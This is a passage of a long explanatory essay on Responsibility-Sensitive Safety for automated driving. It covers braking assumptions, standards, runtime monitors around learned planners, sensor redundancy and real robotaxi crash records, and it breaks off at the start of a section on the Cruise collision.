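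On a downhill slope, gravity pulls the car forward and the tyres press less firmly on the road. At a gradient of 10%, the same car can brake at only 3.9 m/s², so it can't meet the example requirement of 4 m/s². A bend also weakens braking, because the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car. At 30 m/s on an unbanked curve with a radius of 300 metres, the car can again brake at only about 3.9 m/s².

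The ego car may not have accurate information about the state of its own brakes and tyres. Brakes fade when hot and weaken when wet, and tyres lose their tread. The car has even less information about the car in front. Most vehicles can't brake harder than about 9.8 m/s², but an owner can fit better brakes or tyres. A regulator could order manufacturers to cap the braking rate, which would make B true by design. Koopman and colleagues point out that too strict a cap would lengthen stopping distances and cause other crashes, for instance when a lone car has to stop for an obstacle.

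Two cars on the same stretch of road can also have different grip. In snow, the front car may brake in a cleared tyre track while the ego car, slightly to one side, is on ice. Koopman and colleagues calculate a safe distance of more than half a kilometre at 25 m/s when the ego car is on ice and the front car is on a good surface.

Their worst case is a valley with ice at the bottom. The front car slides down one side and up the other, then slides back and hits the ego car, which has slid down after it. A single set of values for all conditions would have to cover this case, and so would require a following distance that other drivers wouldn't tolerate on a summer's day.

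### A separate proof for each set of conditions

Koopman and colleagues reject putting probabilities into the formula, such as a distribution of braking rates instead of a maximum, because the result would no longer be a proof. They also reject using a "worst case" that is only probably the worst, because it merely hides the uncertainty.

One proposal is to divide the conditions in which a car is meant to drive into many small regions. Each region sets bounds on factors such as friction, slope and speed, and has its own safe distance, calculated for the worst case within those bounds. One region might cover a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 miles an hour. Another might cover every hill with patches of ice, because a car there should be cautious whatever the exact slope. The car switches regions as conditions change, and if it is outside all of them, it falls back on defensive behaviour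 such as stopping.

A new region is worthwhile only if it noticeably shortens the gap in a common situation and the car can detect when it applies, which might require testing the brakes from time to time. Engineers can physically test the worst case of each region. They could start with a cautious car, limited to perhaps 20 km/h in many places, and add less restrictive regions as they prove them.

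Koopman and colleagues admit that this may look like merely moving the uncertainty. The proof within a region uses no probabilities, but the car may have chosen the wrong region. They suggest choosing the region by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from prior expectations and updates them with evidence. For example, a child is unlikely to run into the road in the middle of the night, but more likely to do so if children are nearby. If a ball rolls into the street, the car should slow down sharply and expect a child to follow.

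This separation lets engineers measure how often a car misjudges the friction of a road without waiting for it to crash, and a mistake about ice is no longer a reason to doubt the geometry. But the overall guarantee is now only as strong as the choice of region, and Koopman and colleagues leave the mathematics of that choice to future work.

Moving between regions is also a problem, because each region's proof assumes that the car starts with a safe gap. At 25 m/s on a dry road, the example values require a gap of 50 metres. If the ego car reaches ice on which it can brake at only 1 m/s², while the front car still has good grip, it needs almost 300 metres. It is therefore already too close when it enters the new region, and the new proof doesn't apply.

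The ego car has to prepare before it reaches the ice. If both cars have slowed to 10 m/s by then, a gap of 53 metres is enough. Koopman and colleagues recommend this in near-freezing weather for bridges, which a car can find on its map. Preparing doesn't help with a sudden spill or a road that freezes without warning.

### Who sets the values

The main attempt to settle the assumptions internationally came from the IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards. According to *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), its working group set out to define a formal mathematical model for the decisions of automated vehicles. The standard it published, IEEE 2846-2022, covers only the assumptions about other road users that are used in such models.

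It lists kinds of assumption for different situations. As Certad and colleagues apply it, a car following another needs a bound on how hard the car ahead may brake. If a vehicle is also behind, bounds are needed on how fast that vehicle may accelerate and how weakly it may brake. A pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk requires nine bounds, including one on how quickly the pedestrian may change direction. The bounds should cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", meaning it is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate. Certad and colleagues took their numbers from the Aachen footage.

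*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard covers only a minimum set of assumptions about movement and leaves regulators or manufacturers to refine them. The standard also does not specify how the assumptions should depend on where the car is meant to drive and how it is meant to behave. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026), which still discusses the 2022 edition, adds that the standard has no procedure for checking conformity, does not prescribe what the ego car must do, and does not guarantee that conforming vehicles will be safe together.

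The last omission matters most for RSS, because the no-collision theorem holds only if everyone uses compatible values. Suppose one manufacturer assumes that no car brakes harder than 8 m/s², and another lets its cars brake at 10 m/s². Each could defend its choice as reasonable and prove its cars safe under its own assumptions. But if a car from the first company follows one from the second at 70 metres, they can still have the collision at 34 km/h.

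Common values would prevent this, but Ciuffo and colleagues warn that fixing them by law could hinder innovation, because manufacturers would gain nothing from faster responses or better brakes. They prefer values that regulators can revise as technology improves. The Chinese industry standard cited on Mobileye's RSS page goes further than the IEEE standard by using RSS itself as its basis.

Some regulators have fixed numbers without using RSS. UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems in Europe, Japan and elsewhere, contains a formula for the distance a car must leave behind it when it changes lanes. The formula assumes that the driver behind takes 1.4 seconds to react and then brakes at 3 m/s² to match the merging car's speed, and it leaves a gap equal to the distance travelled in one second. For two cars at 30 m/s, the result is 30 metres, less than half the 70 metres that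 RSS requires with the example values. The UN formula only gives the driver behind time to match the merging car's speed, whereas RSS also allows for an emergency stop by the merging car.

Where no such rule applies, some cars leave even less than the shorter distance. In *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025) tested commercially available systems on a highway near Nashville, where the UN regulation is not in force. They had enough data to judge the gaps for three cars. None of the three designs met the UN requirements, and all three cars made lane changes that forced the car behind to slow down.

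## Enforcing the rule around a learned driving system

A self-driving car's planner, the software that chooses its next move, usually combines numerical optimisation with machine learning, and Hasuo notes that it is hard to prove that such software complies with RSS. Engineers can avoid the need for this proof by checking what the planner does.

### Checking actions instead of counting miles

The usual alternative is to drive many miles and count the accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that their safety target would require 30 billion miles. Covering that distance would take 1,000 cars, driving day and night, about 114 years, and the count would have to start again after any change to the planning code.

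They also reject two common shortcuts for showing that a car is safe. Some companies count disengagements, the times a human safety driver has to take over, because these happen more often than accidents. But a car can drive a long way on easy roads without a disengagement, and near-accidents may be a poor guide to the rare, difficult cases. Other companies test the car on a long list of scenarios, which can lead engineers to tune the car to the list.

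With a fixed rule, the car checks each action as it drives. It calculates a few distances from current positions and speeds, which takes little enough computing to repeat many times a second. The proof that the rule prevents collisions doesn't depend on the planner, so a new version of the planner doesn't need a new proof. Engineers still have to re-examine the sensing software, the checking code and the braking controller whenever they change them.

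### A planner, a monitor and a simple controller

In Mobileye's 2017 design, the planner chooses among roughly 10,000 manoeuvres, such as overtaking the car in front or following it at a certain distance. It scores them, partly with machine learning, and chooses again every tenth of a second. RSS limits the commands the planner may issue.

Hasuo describes a general way to put RSS around a planner, using an older design called the *simplex architecture*. It has three parts:

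1. The *advanced controller*, here the learned planner, normally drives the car. It pursues comfort, progress and fuel economy as well as safety.
2. The *decision module* monitors the RSS safety condition.
3. The *baseline controller* is a simple program that carries out the proper response. The decision module hands it control when the safety condition is about to fail, and returns control to the planner once the condition holds comfortably again.

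Suppose the ego car is 75 metres behind another car, both are doing 30 m/s, and the planner outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s² to close the gap. With the example values, the safe distance is 70 metres, so the monitor allows this. A third of a second later, the gap has hardly changed, but the safe distance has grown to 75 metres because the ego car is going faster. The monitor now hands control to the baseline controller, which brakes at 4 m/s² or harder.

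The response time ρ has to cover all the time between the start of danger and the braking: the wait for the next check, the calculation, the handover and the delay in the brakes. If a monitor checks ten times a second, the wait alone can take up a third of the 0.3-second response time.

The example also shows why a planner should not rely on the monitor. Braking for a fraction of a second makes the gap safe again, but if the planner then accelerated as before, the car would lurch between speeding up and braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues intend the limits for extreme cases and expect a planner that accounts for comfort to keep the car well within those limits.

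### What the proof covers

The proof covers the combination of planner, monitor and baseline controller. In the car-following case, the ego car will not run into the car ahead, whatever the planner proposes, as long as:

- the car starts with a safe gap;
- the monitor has correct positions and speeds;
- the handover and the start of braking take no longer than ρ;
- the car can brake at b or harder;
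- the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than B.

The guarantee holds however bad the planner is, even if it tries to ram the car ahead at every opportunity, though the ride would then be very uncomfortable. The proof also doesn't show that the car will ever arrive, since a car that stops and stays put satisfies the guarantee.

The guarantee also covers only scenarios that have a rule. Hasuo's version of RSS needs a separate rule for each driving scenario, and where no rule applies, the planner drives unsupervised. Hasuo considers this acceptable because each new rule makes the car safer in the scenarios it covers, and a rule that has been proved does not need to be proved again.

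*Causal Scene Narration* (2026) deals with planners built on vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and produce driving commands. Such a planner may misread a direction or respond to something that isn't there. RSS monitors check distances and speeds, so they would not detect an error that keeps the car at a safe distance from others, such as turning left instead of right.

A monitor can also check whether the proof's assumptions hold on the road. Strauss and Mitsch used their computer-checked model to derive monitors that compare two successive observations and test whether the model allows the change between them. If it does, the safety proof covers the new situation. If the car ahead has braked harder than B, or the ego car has not slowed as predicted, the monitor reports that the proof no longer applies. The theorem prover runs in advance, so the car only has to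 do some arithmetic.

### RSS software and simulated tests

Intel's *ad-rss-lib* is an open-source C++ library that performs the monitor's calculations. The rest of the car's software has to supply a "world model" that describes the road users and the roads they are on. Intel's *C++ library for integrating Responsibility Sensitive Safety (RSS) with automated driving maps* helps build this model from a map.

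The driving simulator CARLA includes the library. According to CARLA's *RSS Sensor*, one component treats each pairing of the ego car with an element of its surroundings as a separate situation, calculates a proper response for each and combines the responses. A second component restricts the commands that reach the vehicle. Unlike in the simplex design, the planner keeps control, and the software only limits its commands to the permitted range. If the planner commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² when the limit is −4 m/s², the car brakes at 4 m/s².

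CARLA describes the feature as a work in progress. Intel no longer accepts patches to its *C++ Library for Responsibility Sensitive Safety* and tells anyone who still needs it to maintain their own copy.

Researchers have also combined RSS with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes a framework called SARL that applies an RSS-based safety layer while the program learns to drive and afterwards.

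Some of the most informative measurements come from safety layers that use rules other than RSS, so they are evidence about the architecture and only indirectly about RSS. In *SafetyNet* (2021), a fallback layer around a learned planner reduced simulated collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%. It also made the car more hesitant, increasing what the researchers call passive behaviour by 29.5%.

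*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tested a learned driver with a fault that hid an object in the lane from the planner. The driver hit the object in every run. With a separate safety layer, the car braked in time but didn't finish its route, partly because the researchers ended each run when emergency braking stopped the car. In another simulator, they let the safety layer pass its constraints back to the planner, which could then replan earlier. A significant fraction of those runs reached the end of the route.

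A car that has stopped also needs a way to start moving again. *AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a recovery stage to existing learned planners. If a rule-based checker rejects all of a planner's proposals, a vision-language model chooses a type of manoeuvre, such as creeping forward, reversing or steering round the obstacle. The same checker tests each new attempt before the car carries it out. On a benchmark of unusual situations, the system improved all three planners tested, mainly by preventing collisions, and almost eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. In some cases where it prevented a collision, the car stayed stopped permanently because no manoeuvre passed the check. On a second benchmark, the rides became less comfortable.

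These results fit the theory well. A safety layer can prevent most of a planner's collisions, but in some of those cases the car is delayed instead, and it needs a capable planner or a recovery system to get moving again.

The handover can itself fail. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that the logic for switching between redundant systems adds complexity and new faults, and that research on safety algorithms tends to neglect both.

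### Moving the planner off the car

In Dehler and colleagues' system, a remote server plans the car's path over a wireless link, and the car can take the planning back. They are unusual in measuring the handover.

They first measured ρ by making an object appear in front of the car in 500 simulation runs and timing the car's reaction. In 99% of cases, the car reacted within 0.319 seconds using its own computer and within 0.450 seconds using the server. With the other example values and both cars at 30 m/s, these times give safe distances of 71 metres for local planning and 77 metres for remote planning.

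Dehler and colleagues add a "guarded" state instead of bringing planning back on board whenever the gap falls below 77 metres. In this state, remote planning continues, but the car starts its own planner at a low update rate and gives it the settings for the proper response. This preparation cuts the average switching time from 96 to 54 milliseconds. The car switches to its own planner and brakes only when the gap is too short for the local response time plus the switching time, which happens at 73 metres in this example.

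They ran six simulated scenarios ten times with each of three methods. The RSS method greatly reduced the time the car spent in dangerous situations while the server was planning. But the car also used the server less, especially at junctions, where dangerous situations are more common.

They also made eight drives on public roads in Ulm, in which a second vehicle deliberately created dangerous situations. They lengthened the response times to 0.789 and 0.87 seconds, partly to allow for real sensors and partly to make such situations easier to create. The guarded state avoided an unnecessary switch seven times and prepared the car for a necessary one six times. Four times, the situation went straight from safe to dangerous, leaving no time to prepare.

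The drives show that the switching works, but they don't establish the RSS guarantee. The proof needs an upper limit on the response time, and the car exceeds the value the paper uses 1% of the time. At ten planning cycles a second, that is once every ten seconds on average. Dehler and colleagues argue that the next cycle follows a tenth of a second later and will probably be fast enough. But they also note that heavy traffic slows the computing, so the late responses may come when the gaps are shortest. For the switching time, the paper uses an average, which is even less suitable as an upper limit.

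### What counts as a perception error

All these proofs assume that the car knows where everyone is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception separately because engineers can test it on recordings. What the car does next hardly affects whether the software finds the pedestrian in a recorded scene, so engineers can run each new version on the same data. They can't test a planner that way, because other drivers would have reacted differently to a different plan.

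Two kinds of error matter for safety. A *safety-critical miss* occurs when the car mistakes a dangerous situation for a safe one, and a *safety-critical ghost* occurs when it mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one. A ghost may make the car brake hard at high speed with another car close behind. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* treats ghosts as less of a concern, because a following driver who keeps a safe distance will be able to stop. But the motorway data show that many drivers don't keep that distance.

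RSS helps to decide which errors matter. If the software overlooks an object 50 metres off the road, the proper response does not change, so the error does not affect safety. But an error that looks small can be serious. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead. A position error of 5 metres is only about 3% of the distance, but it can determine whether the software places the vehicle in the car's lane or on the roadside. The car must brake at 3 m/s² if the vehicle is in its lane, but need not brake hard if the vehicle is on the roadside. The researchers therefore measure sideways position relative to the lane.

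### Multiplying error rates

Testing perception on recordings alone would be infeasible, because engineers would need more than a billion hours of them to show that perception causes less than one serious error per billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore propose three separate sensing systems based on different technologies, such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Each system judges whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority.

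The car then misses a danger only if at least two systems miss it. Suppose each system has a probability of at most p per hour of a miss, and the same for a ghost. If the errors are independent, the probability that a particular pair of systems both miss is at most p². To allow for some dependence, the paper multiplies this by a factor c, which is 1 for independent errors. There are three possible pairs and two kinds of error, so

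probability of a serious error per hour ≤ 6cp²

If each system makes one error of each kind per 100,000 hours, p is 10⁻⁵. With c equal to 1, the result is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the target of one per billion hours. Engineers can test the three systems separately, so they need about 100,000 hours of data instead of a billion.

That figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate. A system with exactly this error rate has about a 37% chance of getting through 100,000 hours without an error. For 95% confidence, engineers would need about 300,000 error-free hours, which is still feasible.

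*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* describes a version with two systems, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar. If each fails once in 10,000 hours, both fail together once in 100 million hours. The paper contrasts this with testing a single system for 10 million hours, which it equates with 30 billion miles. At 30 miles an hour, 10 million hours is 300 million miles, so testing a single system is far less impractical than the paper suggests.

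Two systems also can't form a majority. If the car brakes whenever either one reports danger, a miss requires two errors but a ghost requires only one. If it waits for both to agree, ghosts become rare but a single miss can cause a crash. The multiplication therefore works for only one kind of error at a time. Mobileye nevertheless uses the two-system version today. Its *True Redundancy* claims that tens of thousands of hours of data will be enough to validate each channel, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges its sensors first.

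### Are the errors independent?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the assumption with examples. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while metal objects can cause errors in radar but not in cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but they expect it to make cameras miss objects and lidar detect objects that aren't there, so the two would seldom make the same kind of error.

This is plausible for those causes, but different types of sensors may still perform poorly in the same situations. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists this as one way a monitoring architecture can fail, along with dependence on a shared external system such as GPS. An error in a map that all the channels use would have a similar effect.

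Even a mild version of the problem makes joint failures much more common. Suppose each system still makes one error per 100,000 hours on average, but all the errors occur in the worst 1% of driving conditions, where the systems fail independently of each other. In those conditions, each system is 100 times as likely to fail as it is on average, so two systems are 10,000 times as likely to fail together. Over all driving, joint failures are therefore 100 times as frequent as the simple multiplication gives. In the formula, c is 100, and the car makes a serious error up to 60 times as often as the target allows.

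The design could tolerate a c of 100 if each system were ten times as reliable, which would take about a million hours of data to test. Measuring c is harder. A given pair of systems fails together about once in 100 million hours if c is 100, and about once in 10 billion hours if c is 1. In either case, 100,000 hours of recordings would almost certainly contain no joint failure. The data can therefore support the value of p, but not the step of multiplying the systems' failure probabilities. Engineers could learn more by recording mainly in conditions that are hard for every sensor, and by checking whether the systems' smaller, more frequent errors coincide.

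If engineers fix the errors they find in the recordings and then test on the same recordings, the system will do better in those tests than on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make this objection to scenario tests, but it also applies to their own proposal unless engineers set some recordings aside for testing or collect new ones.

### Margins for measurement error

If the sensors detect an object but measure it imprecisely, the car can keep a larger gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a 10% error in distance realistic for affordable sensors. The car would then need a measured gap of 77 metres to be sure of a true gap of 70. It must also allow for errors in speed. If the car ahead is travelling at 29 m/s when the sensors measure 30, its stopping distance will be almost 4 metres shorter, so the gap has to be that much longer.

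*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) outlines how to include such margins in a proof. The model would have separate variables for the true and perceived positions and a limit on the distance between them, which would determine the required margin. Hasuo also points to PURSS, a project by Salay and colleagues to make RSS tolerate uncertainty in machine-learned perception.

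The values in the formula can also be uncertain. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers a car that estimates the friction under the vehicle ahead, which determines how hard that vehicle can brake. One component makes the estimate, and another uses it to calculate the safe distance. This division resembles the proposal by Koopman and colleagues to keep uncertainty about the road out of the geometry.

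A margin works only if the error has a known limit. A neural network normally has no such limit, only error rates measured on test data, so the car's guarantee becomes probabilistic. A margin also doesn't help if the software misses a pedestrian entirely, so the design needs redundant sensors too.

### Mobileye's current architecture

A majority vote works for yes-or-no questions, such as whether to brake, but it can fail when there are many possible answers. For example, three systems may each propose a different shape for the lane ahead, which RSS uses to determine which car is in front of which. For such cases, Mobileye uses a design called Primary–Guardian–Fallback. The Primary and the Fallback can each drive the car and propose a path. The Guardian only checks whether the Primary's path is safe. The car follows the Primary's path if the Guardian accepts it, and the Fallback's path otherwise.

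For a yes-or-no question, this gives the same answer as a majority vote. In general, the car follows a bad path only if two of the three parts make a mistake. Either the Guardian approves a bad path from the Primary, or the car switches to the Fallback, rightly or wrongly, and the Fallback's path is bad. The error rates therefore multiply as before, provided the errors are independent, a condition Mobileye states in its slides on the majority vote.

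BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which takes over the driving in some conditions, has a similar structure. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the car normally follows a system that combines all its sensors and provides a comfortable ride. It also calculates safety constraints from each sensor channel separately, and switches to a fallback path if the car violates at least two of them. Requiring two violations helps prevent emergency stops for objects that don't exist.

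Mobileye now sets separate goals for perception and planning. For perception, it aims for the longest possible average time between errors that lead to a crash. For planning, it aims for "zero events" and expects RSS to achieve this. Only accidents that the car causes according to RSS count as events, so a car could meet the goal and still be in collisions.

The target for the whole car has also changed. The target in the 2017 paper was a car a thousand times safer than a human driver. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) ask that the average time between failures at least match the human figure, and that the company eliminate "unreasonable risk" and be open about where it draws the line. They add the second requirement because human statistics include drunk and distracted drivers, so matching the average is not enough.

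The lower minimum weakens the original argument against test driving, because a large fleet can drive the 30 million miles needed to match the human record. But no number of miles can show that unreasonable risk has been eliminated until someone has defined what is reasonable.

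## Finding the harms that fall outside the guarantee

A car that meets Mobileye's goal of "zero events" can still be in collisions, and the definitions of RSS show which ones. Any assumption in RSS can turn out to be false, and a duty that depends on a condition lapses when the condition is not met. An auditor can therefore work through the rules like this:

1. List every assumption about other road users, the road and the car, and every duty that applies only under some condition.
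2. Suppose that one of them fails while the ego car does everything RSS requires.
3. Ask who gets hurt.
4. Ask what else the ego car could have done to prevent the injury or make it less serious, and whether RSS required, allowed or forbade it.

| Assumption or condition | What can happen when it fails | Who gets hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Other road users respond properly | Someone drives into the ego car or across its path | People in either vehicle, or a pedestrian |
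| The car ahead brakes no harder than B | The ego car runs into it from a "safe" distance | People in both cars |
| No hidden pedestrian steps out | The ego car cannot stop in time | The pedestrian |
| The evasive duty applies only if a manoeuvre avoids the collision altogether | The car has no duty to soften an unavoidable collision | Whoever it hits |
| An evasive manoeuvre must respect the limits towards everyone else | The car may not accept a scrape to avoid a worse impact | The person in its path |
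| The rules concern collisions between the ego car and someone else | Injuries after the first impact, and dangers without contact, do not count | Someone trapped under the car, or a patient waiting for an ambulance |

### Collisions that others start

Robotaxi records give an idea of how many collisions other drivers start, and how many of those a careful car can avoid. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest record, which is useful here whether or not Waymo's software contains anything like RSS.

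By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. They were in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and its injury crash rate allows for the 32% of those crashes that nobody reports to the police.

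Kusano and colleagues (2025) published an earlier peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, they found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections. With almost five times the mileage, the reductions are now 93% and 96%.

For its own comparison, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, first removed the crashes that a human driver would probably not have reported to the police, because robotaxi companies must report even trivial bumps. Only 22% of 736 crashes remained. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that 64 of these involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles.

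These totals don't show who started the crashes. Waymo does not publish fault, which it calls a legal determination, but its figures for each type of crash allow a rough estimate. Waymo counts vehicles, so a collision between two human drivers adds two to the benchmark, one for the driver who started it and one for the other. A car that never started a collision, but avoided other drivers' mistakes only as well as people do, would therefore be in about half as many two-car collisions as the benchmark.

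| Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | Human benchmark | Half the benchmark | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front to rear | 169 | 85 | 88 |
| At intersections | 404 | 202 | 15 |
| Sideways, such as lane changes | 68 | 34 | 12 |

The front-to-rear figure is what you would expect if Waymo's cars never hit anyone from behind but were hit from behind as often as other cars. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those in the benchmark.

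The result is very different at intersections, where other drivers' mistakes alone would have put human drivers in about 202 injury crashes and Waymo's cars were in 15. Even if other drivers started all 15, Waymo's cars avoided more than nine in ten of the crashes that others would have started. This estimate is crude, because both drivers are sometimes at fault and Waymo's cars may meet more or fewer reckless drivers than an average car does, but only a very large correction would bring 202 down to 15.

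The airbag figures also suggest that other vehicles usually ran into the Waymo, since frontal airbags usually fire in a car that drives into something and seldom in one that gets hit from behind. Airbags went off in about 80 of Waymo's crashes, but the Waymo's own airbags went off in only about 13 of those, or one in six. In the benchmark, the proportion is about two in three.

RSS's basic limits would not require most of this avoidance. At an intersection, usually only the evasive clause makes a car with priority respond to a driver who fails to give way. A car that obeyed the basic limits but ignored the evasive clause could be blameless and still be in far more intersection crashes than Waymo's cars. RSS misses fewer chances to avoid being hit from behind, because a car waiting in a queue can rarely get out of the way.

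An older Waymo study supports the same conclusion for fatal crashes. The company reconstructed fatal crashes between human road users in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. If it had been no better than people at responding, all the crashes in the second group would still have happened, and none would have been its fault.

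Waymo ran these simulations on its own software, and road data cannot yet confirm the results. The company says its cars have not driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths.

### Crashes and claims

The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared the insurance claims that other people made against Waymo with those they made against human drivers. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer claims for property damage and none for bodily injury. A later study of 25 million miles found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison included only drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety equipment.

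Crash statistics include every injury crash that involves the car, while liability claims cover only the harm that somebody tries to hold it liable for. If a driver runs into a stationary Waymo and breaks a wrist, the crash adds one to Waymo's injury count but would not normally lead to a successful claim against Waymo. The same is true if a pedestrian is hurt in a collision that everyone agrees the car could not have been expected to avoid.

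Claims are therefore closer to what RSS means by "responsible", although insurers and courts apply the law rather than RSS. Other drivers could keep hitting a car that had no claims against it, and an auditor who looked only at claims would miss those collisions. Injury claims fell by more (92%) than injury crashes (82%), which fits the estimate that others start most of the remaining crashes. But the two figures come from different periods and use different benchmarks, so the gap between them doesn't measure that share.

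### A child between queuing cars

The assumption that no hidden pedestrian will step out failed in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. At about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car with no one inside hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, has studied video from the car and from a school security camera.

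According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles in the opposite lane were queuing for a stop sign. The child got out of the last vehicle on the side away from the Waymo, went towards its front, and quickly crossed the road between that vehicle and a large SUV. The weather was clear and the road was dry, but the queue hid the child.

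The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. It braked, hit the child near its front-right headlight and stopped almost immediately. The child had come from the left, so they had almost got past the car when it hit them. They reported minor injuries.

Waymo said the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, according to School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*. In the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

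By the same figures, the car would have stopped short of the child if it had been going 15 mph instead of 17. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and 17² − 6² is about 16², so the braking that slowed the car from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped it from 16 mph in the same distance. Waymo's comparison is about how well the car braked, and does not establish whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly beside a queue of cars outside a school.

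A 15 mph limit had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) before the crash site. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) infers that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but the published figures don't establish it, because a car that left the slower zone at 15 mph could reach 17 mph within 40 feet by accelerating at only about 0.5 m/s², or slightly harder to reach it before braking began.

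NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened its own investigation five days after the crash. The investigation, described in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), covers whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time and kept to the speed limits. The document mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It describes the child running out from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB's later account describes a queue. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its preliminary findings in March 2026.

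RSS would have required the car to brake once the child came into view, and the car did brake. The requirements before that point depend on the version of RSS. Under the rule in Mobileye's crash study, the car's average speed had to be lower than the child's. The Waymo averaged roughly 18 km/h or more, and the child in Mobileye's example runs at 10 km/h, so the car would almost certainly have been responsible. To satisfy the rule while passing 1 metre from the queue, it would have needed to drive at about 7 km/h.

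Under the final version of the original paper, the car's blame depends on whether the regulator had set a stricter assumption for streets near schools. If that assumption applied only where the limit was 15 mph, the car would have been blameless because it was 40 feet past the end of that zone.

### Slow and fast impacts

RSS treats hitting a child at 6 mph the same as hitting the child at 14 mph, but the difference matters to the child because the car carries more than five times as much energy at the higher speed.

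A car can comply with RSS and still hit someone much faster than necessary. Suppose the Waymo braked at 8 m/s². A car that braked at 4 m/s², the minimum in the example values, over the same distance would also have met the braking requirement, but it would have hit the child at about 13 mph.

The evasive clause does not help, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply it only when a manoeuvre would avoid the collision altogether.

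An easy fix would be for RSS to require a car that cannot avoid a collision to brake at the permitted maximum, which is compatible with all the basic limits.

Severity also matters when comparing safety records. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Under RSS, a car that caused one of these bumps by failing to respond properly would be responsible in the same sense as if it had killed someone.

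### Swerves and hard braking that RSS forbids

The rules sometimes forbid the action that would do the least harm. Suppose the ego car is travelling at 70 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. If it starts braking at 8 m/s² after 0.3 seconds, it hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h. It could miss the pedestrian by also moving a metre to the left, but it would then scrape another car that is alongside at the same speed.

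A scrape between cars moving at the same speed rarely injures anyone, but an impact at 30 km/h can kill a pedestrian. RSS still forbids swerving to avoid the pedestrian, because the self-driving car may not move towards a neighbouring car when the gaps between them are unsafe. This follows from Mobileye's decision that a car may not choose a light collision to escape a heavy one. Here, that decision protects the people in the next car but exposes the pedestrian to the more serious collision.

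The formal definition also rules out swerves that would hurt nobody. It requires sideways acceleration to stay within the ordinary limit throughout an evasive manoeuvre. At the 0.2 m/s² used in the cut-in example, a car takes more than three seconds to move a metre sideways. The ego car has only about 1.4 seconds between starting to respond and reaching the pedestrian, so it would hit the pedestrian even if the next lane were empty.

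A regulator could raise the limit, but the same number determines how much room cars must leave each other in neighbouring lanes. A separate limit for emergencies would avoid changing that spacing. Without one, the formal rule falls short of the informal fifth rule on steering into a free lane.

The limit on braking can have a similar effect. RSS does not let the car brake harder than B when another car is too close behind, because the driver behind relies on that limit. If B is 8 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 12.1 metres to stop within the limit, but only 9.6 metres if it brakes at 10 m/s². If a child is 10 metres away when the brakes take hold, the car that keeps to the limit hits the child at about 21 km/h, and the car that brakes harder stops in time. Braking that hard might cause a rear-end collision, but the people in those cars, unlike the child, have seat belts and crumple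 zones.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

Several of these gaps appeared in one crash on 2 October 2023, when a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit and then dragged a woman whom another driver had already struck. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other by the engineering firm Exponent.

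| Seconds from impact | What happened | Speed of the Cruise car |
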